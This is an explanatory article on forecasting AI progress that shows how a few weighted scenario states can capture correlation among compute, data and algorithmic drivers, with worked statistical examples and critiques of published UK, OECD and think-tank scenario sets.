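# Using a few scenario states to represent correlated drivers in forecasts of AI progress

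## The drivers of AI forecasts and why their correlation matters

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) often start from three inputs, or drivers: computing power, data, and algorithms. A forecaster estimates how fast each driver will grow, then combines the estimates to infer how capable AI systems might be in some future year. Each driver is uncertain, and the drivers tend to rise and fall together. A forecaster who ignores this correlation will usually understate the chance of very fast and very slow progress. Forecasting with a small set of scenario states is one way to account for it.

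### Compute, data and algorithms

In AI forecasts, "compute" (computing power) usually means the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training is the process in which a program adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well on examples. Data are those examples, such as text, images and material that other AI systems generate. Algorithmic progress covers better model designs and training methods. It is hard to observe directly, so researchers estimate how much less compute a developer needs today to match the performance of an older model. If a third of the compute is now enough, algorithmic efficiency has tripled.

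All three have grown quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI capabilities and risks, estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about 5 times a year. Training datasets have grown about 2.5 times a year, and algorithmic efficiency 2 to 6 times.

The algorithmic figure is the least certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimates a factor of about six per year. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, also from Epoch AI, surveys the published estimates, whose error bars run from roughly 1.1 to 300 per year. Its author's best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50.

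Algorithms and data are difficult to separate. The same essay argues that much of what researchers have recorded as algorithmic progress may be better data, including text that larger models generate to train smaller ones. DistilBERT, a small language model trained on the outputs of a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. That gain could be counted under either data or algorithms. Data also overlaps with compute, because processing more examples takes more operations. A forecaster who lists all three drivers has to define the boundaries between them to avoid counting the same gain twice.

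### Why forecasters multiply the drivers

Suppose a developer trains a model with ten times more compute, using algorithms that have become three times as efficient. The model should perform about as well as one trained with thirty times the compute and the old algorithms. Thirty is the gain in effective compute, which means the computing power used in training multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. (The multiplication is an approximation, since some algorithmic gains are larger in larger training runs.)

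In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) split compute growth into two factors. Each year, hardware improvements yield about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, and spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold. Algorithms contribute a further factor of 3, so effective compute grows 11.25-fold a year, which they round down to 10. They add that the uncertainties in these factors compound, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a similar figure of over 10-fold a year for the first and largest stage of training.

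Sums are easier to handle than products, so forecasters work with logarithms. The base-ten logarithm of a number is the exponent that ten must be raised to in order to give that number, so it is 2 for a hundred and 3 for a thousand. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. The factors 1.5, 2.5 and 3 have logarithms of 0.176, 0.398 and 0.477, which add up to 1.051, the logarithm of their product, 11.25. One unit on this scale is a factor of ten, also called an order of magnitude.

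### A five-year example

The following example forecasts how much the three drivers will gain over five years. Its figures are invented and were chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Driver | Average gain (orders of magnitude) | Standard deviation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Algorithms | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Data | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

The averages add up to 6 orders of magnitude, a millionfold gain. Compute and algorithms contribute 5 of these, which is what Genewein and colleagues' tenfold yearly growth would produce in five years. The split between the two also roughly matches the past. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that over ten years algorithms contributed more than 4 orders of magnitude and compute 7. The data row simplifies by expressing better data as equivalent compute, which is the extra compute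 a developer would have needed to get the same improvement from the old data.

Each row describes a probability distribution, which assigns probabilities to the values that a quantity can take. All three are normal distributions, which are bell curves symmetrical around their averages. The variance measures spread. It is the average squared distance of the possible values from the distribution's average, with each value weighted by its probability. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it has the same units as the quantity itself. A normally distributed quantity falls within one standard deviation of its average about 68% of the time. For compute, that range is a gain of 2.2 to 3.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor between about 160 and 6,300.

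These spreads are arguably too narrow. The algorithms row has 80% of the probability between 1.2 and 2.8 orders of magnitude. The essay's range of 2- to 50-fold a year would compound to between 1.5 and 8.5 orders of magnitude over five years, though it includes gains from better data.

### Joint distributions and correlation

Three separate distributions do not specify how the drivers combine. A forecaster needs a joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of values the drivers can take.

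The difference is easier to see in a cruder version of the example, which records only whether compute and algorithms end up above or below their averages. Each has a 50% chance of ending up above. If each of the four possible combinations has a probability of 25%, the two drivers are independent, meaning that news about one does not change the odds for the other. Suppose instead that both end up above average with probability one third and both below with probability one third, and that the two mixed outcomes share the remaining third equally. Each driver still has a 50% chance of beating its average, but learning that compute came in high now raises the probability that algorithms did too from one half to two thirds. This is a conditional probability, the chance of one event given that another has happened, and is calculated here as one third divided by one half.

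Covariance expresses this tendency as a number. It is the product of the two drivers' signed distances from their own averages, averaged over all outcomes. It is positive if the drivers tend to land on the same side of their averages and negative if they tend to land on opposite sides. Its size depends on the units, so statisticians divide it by the product of the two standard deviations to get the correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1. If two drivers follow a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.5 produces exactly the split into thirds above. Independent drivers have zero correlation, although zero correlation does not guarantee independence.

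### What correlation does to the total

The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, however the terms are correlated, so the total in the example averages 6 in every case.

The spread behaves differently. Write *a*, *b* and *c* for the distances of the three drivers from their averages. The total's squared distance from its own average is (*a* + *b* + *c*)², which expands into the three squares plus twice each of the products *ab*, *ac* and *bc*. Averaging over all outcomes turns the squares into variances and the products into covariances:

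Variance of the total = sum of the variances + 2 × (sum of the pairwise covariances)

If the drivers are independent, their covariances are zero, so the variance of the total is 0.64 + 0.36 + 0.16 = 1.16 and the standard deviation is 1.08. A total of 8 is then 1.86 standard deviations above the average, and the chance of exceeding it is 3.2%.

If every pair of drivers has a correlation of 0.5 and the values in the table of drivers stay the same, the covariance of compute and algorithms is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24. For compute and data it is 0.16, and for algorithms and data 0.12. These covariances sum to 0.52, which adds 2 × 0.52 = 1.04 to the variance. The variance rises to 2.20, the standard deviation to 1.48, and the chance of exceeding 8 to 8.9%.

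| Pairwise correlation | Standard deviation of total | Middle 80% of outcomes | Chance above 7 | Chance above 8 | Chance above 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.08 | 4.6 to 7.4 | 17.7% | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.48 | 4.1 to 7.9 | 25.0% | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 1.80 | 3.7 to 8.3 | 28.9% | 13.3% | 4.8% |

The effect grows with distance from the average. A correlation of 0.5 makes a total above 7 about 1.4 times as likely, a total above 8 nearly three times, and a total above 9 about eight times. Very high totals generally require several drivers to be high at once, and correlation makes that more common. All three drivers exceed their averages in one case in eight if they are independent, and in one case in four if the correlations are 0.5. The distribution is symmetric, so the chance of a total below 4 also rises, from 3.2% to 8.9%.

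The correlations leave the average gain unchanged only on the logarithmic scale. When gains are expressed as multiples, the median stays at one million, but the average, or expected value, rises from about 22 million to about 340 million because a few enormous outcomes dominate it.

Zero is a poor starting guess for the correlations between drivers, though their actual size is a separate question. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* calls compute and algorithms "tightly coupled", and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model investment in compute as spilling over into algorithmic progress.

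### An early model with separate ranges

In May 2023 Epoch AI released the Direct Approach, an interactive model of when transformative AI might arrive, meaning AI that would cause change comparable to the industrial revolution. The model starts from a scaling law, a formula fitted to past experiments that relates a language model's error to its size and training data. As Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains, Epoch AI extends the formula to the point where a human judge could read the equivalent of a whole scientific paper without being able to tell that a machine wrote it. Epoch AI takes the compute needed to reach that point as the requirement for transformative AI. It intends this as a soft upper bound, since other routes may need less compute.

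The rest of the model uses simulation to project how soon developers will have that much effective compute. In the published specification, each run draws one growth rate for spending, from a normal distribution with a mean of 62.7% a year, and one base rate of algorithmic improvement, from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.55 orders of magnitude a year. It also draws values for the gains from specialised hardware and the limits to growth. For each year, the simulation multiplies investment, compute per dollar and algorithmic efficiency, then compares the product with the requirement. The model's probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of runs that exceed the requirement by then.

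Each of these inputs has its own distribution, and the specification includes no correlation between them. Epoch AI does not describe the inputs as independent, but drawing them separately makes them so. A run that draws fast algorithmic progress keeps that rate from year to year, up to a limit, but it is no more likely than any other run to draw fast growth in spending.

The arithmetic above implies that positive correlation between the growth rates would have widened the forecast distribution of available effective compute. This does not show that the published forecast was too narrow overall, since Epoch AI cautioned that extrapolating trends in this way could produce wider distributions than modeling the economic processes behind them.

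The model's results depend heavily on its input ranges. Epoch AI's inputs at the time gave a median arrival year of 2036. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, replaced some of them with forecasts from a 2022 tournament on existential risks. The median moved to 2052 with the forecasts of the tournament's experts, and to 2065 with those of its superforecasters, people with strong records in general forecasting. Both groups expected slower growth than Epoch AI did in algorithmic efficiency and spending. Several forecasters also wrote that better algorithms would make training cheaper and so hold spending down, which is an argument for negative correlation between the two inputs. Negative correlation narrows the range of the total. In the five-year example, pairwise correlations of −0.25 would lower the chance of exceeding 8 to 0.6%. A model that takes a separate range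 for each input has no way to include arguments for positive or negative correlation.

### The size of a full joint distribution

The most general way to account for correlation is to specify the whole joint distribution, but the number of probabilities required grows quickly with the number of drivers. If each driver can be low, medium or high, three drivers have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations and need 26 probabilities, since the last follows from the total being 100%. A forecaster who splits compute into spending, hardware and chip supply and adds energy has six drivers, which have 729 combinations and need 728 probabilities. If the six were independent, 12 probabilities would be enough, two for each driver.

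Few people write out all 728 probabilities, and probably no one could do it well. A typical one would be the probability that spending is high, hardware progress is low, chip supply and energy are medium, algorithmic progress is high and data is low. There is no historical frequency for such a combination, and a forecaster's intuition about it is unlikely to be reliable.

The alternative is to define a few scenario states, which are mutually exclusive conditions of the world that together cover all cases. Forecasters give each state a probability and forecast every driver separately within each state. If several drivers have higher forecasts in one state than in another, they are positively correlated in the combined forecast, and forecasters don't have to estimate the hundreds of joint probabilities.

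## What a scenario state is and when it accounts for correlation

Scenario states must be mutually exclusive and together cover every case. They account for the correlation between drivers only if whatever distinguishes one state from another also causes the drivers to move.

The first two requirements keep the probabilities consistent. A state's probability is its state weight, and the weights have to add up to 100%. If two states overlap, the forecaster counts some futures twice, and if the states leave a gap, some futures have no probability.

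Only the third requirement deals with correlation. A fair coin toss meets the first two, since it comes up either heads or tails and never both. But the forecasts of compute and algorithmic progress would be the same after heads as after tails, so a forecaster who divided the future by the toss would learn nothing about how the drivers move together.

Investment in AI is a better candidate. It pays for chips and data centres, for researchers and their experiments, and for the licensing or production of data, so a change in investment is likely to push all three drivers in the same direction. A forecaster might define a boom as a five-year period in which annual investment averages more than twice today's level, a bust as one in which it averages less than today's level, and steady growth as anything in between. These thresholds are invented for illustration. Because the definition uses the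 whole period's average, it also covers a future in which investment soars for three years and then collapses.

### Common causes and screening off

The reasoning behind the third requirement comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's book *The Direction of Time* (1956). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) describes his principle that if two events happen together more often than they would by chance, then either one causes the other or an earlier factor, called a common cause, causes both.

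Reichenbach's example was a travelling theatre company whose leading man and leading lady usually eat at the same restaurant. Suppose the food is tainted on 10% of nights, and each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill after tainted food and a 10% chance otherwise. Each is then ill on 17% of nights. Both are ill on 7.3% of nights, of which 6.4% comes from nights with tainted food (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8) and 0.9% from other nights (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on only 2.9% of nights.

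The restaurant accounts for all of this correlation. The leading lady's chance of illness is 80% on a night with tainted food and 10% on any other night, whether or not the leading man is ill. Reichenbach said that the common cause "screens off" one effect from the other. This is now usually called conditional independence, which means that someone who already knows the state learns nothing more about one event from the other.

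Investment can do the same for the drivers. In the cruder version of the five-year example, compute and algorithms each ended up above or below their averages, with a one-third probability that both were above and a one-third probability that both were below. Suppose for simplicity that there are only two equally likely states, boom and bust. Each driver has a 79% chance of ending up above its average in a boom and a 21% chance in a bust, and the two are independent within each state. Both drivers are then above their averages in 62% of booms (0.79 × 0.79) and 4% of busts, or about one third of cases overall. By symmetry, both are below in another third, and one is above and the other below in the rest, so the two states reproduce the original split even though the drivers are uncorrelated within each state.

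The scenario states also explain the correlation. Learning that compute was high raised the probability of high algorithmic progress from 50% to 67% because it raised the probability of a boom from 50% to 79%. A forecaster who already knew there was a boom would have given high algorithmic progress a 79% chance before the news about compute, and the same chance after it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four conditions for a common cause that is either present or absent. The two effects must be independent given that the cause is present, and also given that it is absent. Each effect must be more likely when the cause is present. Any factor that meets all four conditions produces a positive correlation between the effects. For a forecaster, these conditions reduce to two checks on a proposed set of states. If the driver forecasts hardly differ from state to state, the states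 produce hardly any correlation. If knowing one driver would still help predict another once the state is known, some dependence remains within the states.

Within-state dependence is common and has several sources. A boom may be mild or extreme, and both drivers will tend to be higher in an extreme one, so a single "boom" state does not fully screen them off from each other. There may also be a second common cause. A war that cut off chip supplies and scattered research teams would link compute and algorithms in both booms and busts, and screening them off would then require four states, one for each combination of investment and war. One driver may also affect the other directly. If more compute lets researchers test more ideas, algorithmic progress will depend on compute whatever investors do.

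Overlapping definitions cause a different problem. The encyclopedia gives the example of a dart thrown randomly at a board with two overlapping regions. Landing in one region is correlated with landing in the other, and no earlier event screens off the correlation, because the two outcomes are partly the same. If a forecaster counts the same gain under both data and algorithms, no choice of states will remove the resulting correlation.

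Quantities can be correlated in historical data without a common cause. In an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober, sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen over the past few centuries, so years with high water tend to have expensive bread. Compute and algorithmic efficiency have both risen too, so their levels would be correlated even if they were unrelated. A forecaster needs to know whether compute and algorithmic efficiency tend to grow faster than expected in the same circumstances.

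### Scenario stories and scenario states

Governments and research groups have published many sets of AI scenarios. A forecaster who attaches probabilities to one of these sets and uses the scenarios as states will run into problems, as two official sets illustrate.

The first version of the British set is in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which the office prepared for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and published later. The office consulted more than 70 experts, identified 27 uncertain factors and grouped them under five headings: capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics. It described two extreme outcomes for 2030 under each heading, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The office removed those that looked implausible or incoherent, which left 13, and experts then voted for the five that seemed most diverse and interesting.

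The 32 combinations are almost a set of states. If the office had split each heading at a threshold instead of describing only the extremes, every possible future would have fallen into exactly one combination. The final five scenarios don't divide up the possible futures this way, because most combinations have no scenario, and the office warns that the five are not mutually exclusive and that the real future will probably contain elements of all of them. The vote was also for variety, so two of the five having top marks for capability is not evidence of how likely high capability is.

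In June 2026, the Government Office for Science published an update, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). It has six headings because the office now treats job losses separately from AI adoption. A smaller change matters more for forecasting drivers. The office moved shortages of chips, data and algorithms from access to capability, on the grounds that they correlate more directly with capability. In the first version, a scenario could combine these shortages with very high capability. "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", for example, had the top score for capability and the most restricted score for access.

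Scoring compute, data, algorithms and the resulting capability on a single scale is one way to handle the dependence between them. The scale runs from 1, where constraints slow progress, to 5, where progress accelerates. This prevents forecasters from accidentally combining scarce inputs with rapid progress, but they can no longer tell from the score whether chips or ideas are in short supply.

The update again has five scenarios. By 2030, AI outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks in "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", matches most humans at most cognitive tasks in "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", and outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks in "Take-Off". The office repeats that the scenarios are not mutually exclusive and adds that the world could move from one to another.

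The second set comes from *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published in February 2026 (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). In its four scenarios, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The paper illustrates each one with the length of task that AI could complete at least half the time in mid-2030, measured by how long a human expert would take. For software engineering, the lengths are 4 hours, 2 days, 24 days and more than a month.

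Four scenarios that differ in speed overlap less than the British narratives do, but Hobbs and colleagues write that they don't cover every possibility. For instance, AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau. Like the British office, Hobbs and colleagues chose not to give probabilities.

### Ruling out combinations

Both sets contain judgements about which developments go together, although neither contains a single correlation. The British office reached its judgements partly through general morphological analysis, a method for working through the possible combinations of several uncertain factors. As *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2022) describes it, analysts choose the factors, list a few possible values for each, and check whether each pair of values could coexist. They then discard all combinations that contain an impossible pair, which typically removes 90% or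 more of them.

Checking pairs of values takes much less effort than checking whole combinations. Six drivers with three levels each have 729 combinations but only 135 pairs of values, because there are 15 ways to choose two drivers and nine pairs of values for each choice. The analysts also never have to state a probability.

Ruling out a pair nonetheless commits them to a correlation. Suppose that compute and algorithms can each be high or low. The covariance of two such drivers depends on the probabilities of the four combinations:

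Covariance = P(both high) × P(both low) − P(only compute high) × P(only algorithms high)

If the analysts decide that high compute with low algorithmic progress is impossible, one of the last two probabilities becomes zero, and so does the second product. The covariance is then positive as long as both drivers can be high together and low together. The size of the correlation still depends on the remaining probabilities. If the three remaining combinations are equally likely, the correlation is 0.5.

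The method's weakness is that an analyst can only keep or delete a combination. In the boom-and-bust example, the mixed outcomes were less common than the others but still made up a third of all cases. An analyst who deleted them would be claiming that compute and algorithms always land on the same side of their averages, but keeping them would leave no way to record that they were less likely.

Analysts also delete combinations for reasons unrelated to likelihood. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used the technique for its *Advanced AI Possible Futures* scenarios, completed in April 2025. It began with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents could speed up AI research at least threefold, which have 512 combinations. The team thought AI would probably not become a national security priority without that speed-up, so it discarded every combination in which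 the United States and China enter an escalating AI race without it. The team also left out futures in which powerful AI models are free for anyone to download and no large-scale misuse follows. It did not consider these futures unlikely, but it thought the ones with misuse were more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. A reader who inferred correlations from the surviving scenarios would conclude that open models almost always lead to large-scale misuse, which is a stronger claim than the team made. Ritchey allows deletions on normative grounds, but only if analysts use them with care and label them clearly.

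To make sure that each question added something new, the think tank picked nine that were as causally independent of one another as possible. It set aside factors from further up the causal chain, including a global economic crisis, an easing of the AI chip shortage, and a breakthrough in the supply of high-quality training text. This is sensible for writing distinct narratives, but it discards some of the best candidates for states when forecasting the drivers. An economic crisis, for example, could hold back compute and research together.

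The Centre for Future Generations did forecast one driver for the finished narratives, the computing power used in the largest training run. It initially grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in the "Plateau" scenarios and 3.5 in "Take-off", and its growth slows over time in all of them. A point scenario gives each driver a single value in this way, with no uncertainty around it.

### Sorting futures by their outcome

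A forecaster could remove the overlaps between scenarios by defining them more sharply, and close the gaps by adding a state for "anything else". The third requirement is harder to meet. Morphological analysis will not help with it because, as Ritchey points out, comparing pairs involves no reference to causality or its direction. For example, scarce chips and slow progress are compatible whichever of them is the cause.

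The direction of causation matters here because both official sets sort their scenarios by the capability that AI reaches in 2030, which is an effect of the drivers. Conditioning on a common cause of several variables removes the correlation between them, but conditioning on a common effect creates correlation. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes*, a review of statistical methods in genetics, gives the example of an ear, nose and throat clinic. Even if ear infections and throat infections are unrelated in the general population, they are related among the clinic's patients, because a patient without an ear infection must have come for some other reason, which makes a throat infection more likely.

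Slow progress has several possible explanations, and evidence against one makes the others more likely. The scenarios "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" both have the lowest capability score on the scale. In "Slow Burn", progress slows after 2028 because compute is constrained, current model designs reach their limits and good data for specialised work is scarce. In "Open Frontier", it slows after 2028 because geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains and constrains compute. Someone who knew only that capability was low, and then learned that chips had been plentiful, would have to conclude that algorithms or data had held progress back.

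The OECD scenarios have the same structure. Hobbs and colleagues write that progress could stall because larger models stop yielding gains, because developers cannot obtain enough compute and data, or because investment collapses. They add that a stall for technical reasons could coincide with high investment, so the stall scenario covers both high investment and an investment collapse. They write that progress could continue through larger training runs *or* further algorithmic innovations. They describe several drivers advancing at once only in the case of accelerating progress.

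The five-year example shows how strong the trade-off can be. Suppose that the three drivers are independent and that a forecaster learns their exact total. This narrows the range of each driver. For normal distributions, the variance that remains is

Remaining variance = original variance − (covariance with the total)² ÷ variance of the total

Because the drivers are independent, each one's covariance with the total equals its own variance. The remaining variance for compute is therefore 0.64 − 0.64² ÷ 1.16 = 0.2869. The same calculation gives 0.2483 for algorithms and 0.1379 for data.

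With the total fixed, if compute and algorithms together come in higher than expected, data must come in lower by the same amount. The sum of compute and algorithms must then have the same variance as data:

0.2869 + 0.2483 + 2 × covariance = 0.1379

The two drivers, which were previously unrelated, now have a covariance of −0.1986. Dividing that by 0.2669, the product of their remaining standard deviations, gives a strong negative correlation of −0.74.

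If every pair of drivers has a correlation of 0.5 to begin with, the calculation is the same but the inputs change. The covariance with the total becomes 0.64 + 0.24 + 0.16 = 1.04 for compute, 0.72 for algorithms and 0.44 for data, and the variance of the total is 2.20.

| Once the total is fixed | Drivers independent at first | Drivers correlated at 0.5 at first |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of compute | 0.2869 | 0.1484 |
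| Variance of algorithms | 0.2483 | 0.1244 |
| Variance of data | 0.1379 | 0.0720 |
| Covariance of compute and algorithms | −0.1986 | −0.1004 |
| Correlation of compute and algorithms | −0.74 | −0.74 |

The correlation is again −0.74. Once the total is fixed, the three deviations must sum to zero, and this constraint largely overrides the drivers' original correlations. For three drivers with equal spreads and equal pairwise correlations, each correlation would become exactly −0.5 for any starting value below 1.

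No published scenario specifies an exact total, and a range weakens the effect. If the forecaster knows only that the total lies between 5 and 7, the correlation between compute and algorithms falls from 0 to −0.46 if they started out independent, or from 0.5 to −0.28 if they started out correlated.

A forecaster who ignored the trade-offs between drivers within each state would overstate how closely the drivers are linked. Suppose the drivers are independent, and the forecaster divides the future by whether their total is below 5, from 5 to 7, or above 7. The forecaster predicts each driver perfectly within each range but treats the drivers as unrelated there. Compute averages 2.13 orders of magnitude in the lowest range and 3.87 in the highest, while algorithms average 1.51 and 2.49. Because both averages rise from range to range, the combined forecast gives the two drivers a correlation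 of 0.32 when the true value is zero. If the true correlation is 0.5, the same procedure gives 0.57. Including the trade-offs within each range would remove the excess.

Using these ranges as states is also circular. The forecaster has to assign a probability to a total above 7, but that probability is one of the things the forecaster was supposed to get from the driver forecasts.

### Scenarios for testing policy

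None of this makes the official scenarios less useful for their intended purpose. The Government Office for Science wants departments to test their plans against several futures and see where the plans fail. It left new UK government policies out of the narratives for that reason, and it put estimates of likelihood outside the scope of the work. An employment ministry preparing for widespread job losses mainly needs to know what AI systems can do and how widely firms use them. Its plans depend little on whether those capabilities came from more chips or better algorithms, so sorting futures by capability suits it well.

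Outcomes are also easier to check than causes. Two forecasters might argue at length about whether a given year belonged to an investment boom, but they can compare a predicted task length with a measurement. Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025, and their stalled scenario has AI completing 4-hour software engineering tasks in mid-2030. The Government Office for Science cites a measurement of about 12 hours, at a similar success rate, for February 2026, the month their OECD paper came out. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the paper assumed.

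The narratives are also useful to forecasters because they contain causes that the capability scores leave out. The conflict that interrupts chip supplies in "Open Frontier" and the collapse in investment that could produce the OECD's stall would both come before the changes in the drivers. A forecaster can define states by whether such events happen, estimate compute, data and algorithmic progress in each state, and derive the level of capability from those estimates.

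## How a few states produce correlation

Even if a forecaster treats the drivers as independent within each state, they can still be correlated in the combined forecast. The correlation comes from differences in the drivers' averages between states, and the forecaster can calculate its size.

### The calculation in the five-year example

After weighting the states and forecasting every driver within each one, the forecaster combines the drivers in each state as if they were independent, then averages the results across the states using the weights.

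The five-year example uses the three investment states defined earlier, here called "slow" (the bust, weighted 25%), "trend" (steady growth, 50%) and "fast" (the boom, 25%). In the trend state, each driver's average gain equals its overall average. It is lower by the driver's original standard deviation in the slow state and higher by the same amount in the fast state. The weights and shifts are invented, like the rest of the example.

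| | Weight | Compute | Algorithms | Data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain, slow | 25% | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 4.2 |
| Average gain, trend | 50% | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Average gain, fast | 25% | 3.8 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 7.8 |
| Standard deviation within each state | | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.76 |

Within each state, a driver's standard deviation is √0.5 (about 0.71) times its original value. It is smaller because part of the original uncertainty was about which state would occur. Each driver still follows a normal distribution within a state. The drivers are also independent there, so their variances add up to 0.32 + 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.58, and the total has a standard deviation of 0.76.

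The chance that the total exceeds 8 can now be worked out for one state at a time.

| State | Weight | Distance from average to 8, in standard deviations | Chance of exceeding 8 in this state | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 25% | 4.99 | under 0.001% | 0.0% |
| Trend | 50% | 2.63 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Fast | 25% | 0.26 | 39.6% | 9.9% |

The last column adds up to 10.1%. This step uses the law of total probability. Write *s* for a state, *w*ₛ for its weight, and Σ for a sum over all the states. For any event *A*,

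P(*A*) = Σ *w*ₛ P(*A* | *s*)

The probability of an event is the weighted average of its probabilities in each state. *Conditional Expected Value Revisited*, a chapter of the online probability textbook Random, derives this law for any set of events that exclude one another and cover every case. Those are the first two requirements for scenario states, so the law holds even for badly chosen states that meet them, such as the two sides of a coin.

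The joint normal model with correlations of 0.5 gave 8.9%, and independent drivers gave 3.2%. The three states therefore come close to the correlated model, although the forecaster never stated a correlation. The match is not exact because a weighted average of three bell curves is not a bell curve. The states give a higher probability than the normal model for a total above 7 (26.1% against 25.0%) and a lower one for a total above 9 (1.4% against 2.2%).

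The method adds one step to a simulation. Epoch AI's Direct Approach drew a growth rate for spending and a rate of algorithmic improvement separately in each run. A version with states would first draw the state, then draw both rates from the distributions for that state. The two draws would still be separate, but a run in the fast state would tend to get high values for both.

### Where the correlation comes from

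A driver's uncertainty now has two parts, the spread within the states and the distance between their averages. The law of total variance adds them up. With E(*X*) for the overall average of a quantity *X*, and E(*X* | *s*) for its average in state *s*,

Var(*X*) = Σ *w*ₛ Var(*X* | *s*) + Σ *w*ₛ [E(*X* | *s*) − E(*X*)]²

The total variance equals the average variance within the states plus the variance of the state averages. For compute, the variance within each state is 0.32. The state averages are 0.8 below the overall average, equal to it, and 0.8 above it, so their variance is 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.32. The two parts add up to 0.64, the original variance of compute.

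The fraction that comes from the state averages is the between-state share, and for each of the three drivers it is 50%.

Forecasters can also use the law to check whether their forecasts by state combine to reproduce their overall range for a driver. If the forecaster in this example had kept the original standard deviations within every state, compute's variance would have risen from 0.64 to 0.96, because the forecaster would have counted the uncertainty about investment twice. The correlations would have dropped to one third, and the chance of exceeding 8 would have risen to 12.2%.

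Covariance divides in the same way. The law of total covariance is

Cov(*X*, *Y*) = Σ *w*ₛ Cov(*X*, *Y* | *s*) + Σ *w*ₛ [E(*X* | *s*) − E(*X*)] × [E(*Y* | *s*) − E(*Y*)]

*Conditional Expected Value*, another chapter of Random, proves both laws and describes the covariance as the average covariance within the states plus the covariance of the state averages. If the drivers are conditionally independent, every covariance within a state is zero, so all of the covariance comes from differences between the state averages.

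Soch (2021), in *Law of total covariance*, gives a short proof, which starts from the fact that covariance equals the average of a product minus the product of the averages. The same route works with the numbers in the example. For independent drivers, the average of the product is just the product of the averages, so within the states compute times algorithms averages:

- 2.2 × 1.4 = 3.08 in the slow state
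- 3.0 × 2.0 = 6.00 in the trend state
- 3.8 × 2.6 = 9.88 in the fast state

The weighted average of these products is 6.24. The product of the overall averages is 3.0 × 2.0 = 6, so the covariance is 0.24. Dividing by the original standard deviations, 0.8 and 0.6, gives a correlation of exactly 0.5.

The other two pairs also have a correlation of 0.5, with a covariance of 0.16 for compute and data and 0.12 for algorithms and data. The correlations are equal because every driver shifts by one of its own standard deviations in the slow and fast states. Measured in those units, the product of any two drivers' shifts is 1 in the slow state, 0 in the trend state and 1 in the fast state, and the weighted average of these products is 0.5.

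The states explain more of the variance in the total than in any single driver. The total averages 4.2, 6.0 and 7.8 in the three states, and these averages have a variance of 1.62. Adding the variance of 0.58 within states gives 2.20, the same as in the normal model, so differences between states account for 74% of the variance. This share is higher than for a single driver because the three drivers shift in the same direction from state to state, so their shifts add up in full, while their independent deviations within a state partly cancel out. A forecaster's choice of state weights therefore matters more for the combined forecast than for the forecast of any one driver.

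The states also determine how the forecast changes with new evidence. Suppose compute grew by 3.8 orders of magnitude. By Bayes' theorem, the forecaster multiplies each state's weight by the likelihood of that growth in that state, then rescales the weights to sum to 100%. The fast state's weight rises from 25% to 57%, the trend state's falls from 50% to 42%, and the slow state's falls from 25% to 1%. Averaging algorithmic progress across the states with the new weights raises its forecast from 2.0 to 2.34 orders of magnitude. The joint normal model would have raised it to 2.30.

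### Point scenarios with the same averages

If the forecaster keeps the weights and averages but drops the uncertainty within the states, the forecast becomes three point scenarios with totals of exactly 4.2, 6.0 and 7.8. None of these exceeds 8, so the chance of exceeding 8 is zero, compared with 10.1% in the three-state forecast that included the uncertainty.

The point scenarios give a 25% chance of a total above 7, which happens to be almost exactly right. But they give the same 25% for every threshold from 6 to just under 7.8, and zero from 7.8 up.

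Point scenarios also make the drivers perfectly correlated. A gain of 3.8 in compute can only occur together with 2.6 in algorithms and 1.4 in data. In the three-state forecast, compute ends up above its average and algorithms below theirs in 16% of cases, and the reverse happens in another 16%. The point scenarios leave out both the future in which developers have plenty of chips but few new ideas and the one in which better algorithms make up for a chip shortage.

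Moving the scenarios further apart does not solve this. Point scenarios keep only the between-state part of each variance, which here is half. To restore the rest, the forecaster would have to place the outer scenarios 1.41 standard deviations from the average instead of one. The totals would then be about 3.5, 6.0 and 8.5. The chance of exceeding 8 would rise from zero to 25%, and the correlations would still be 1.

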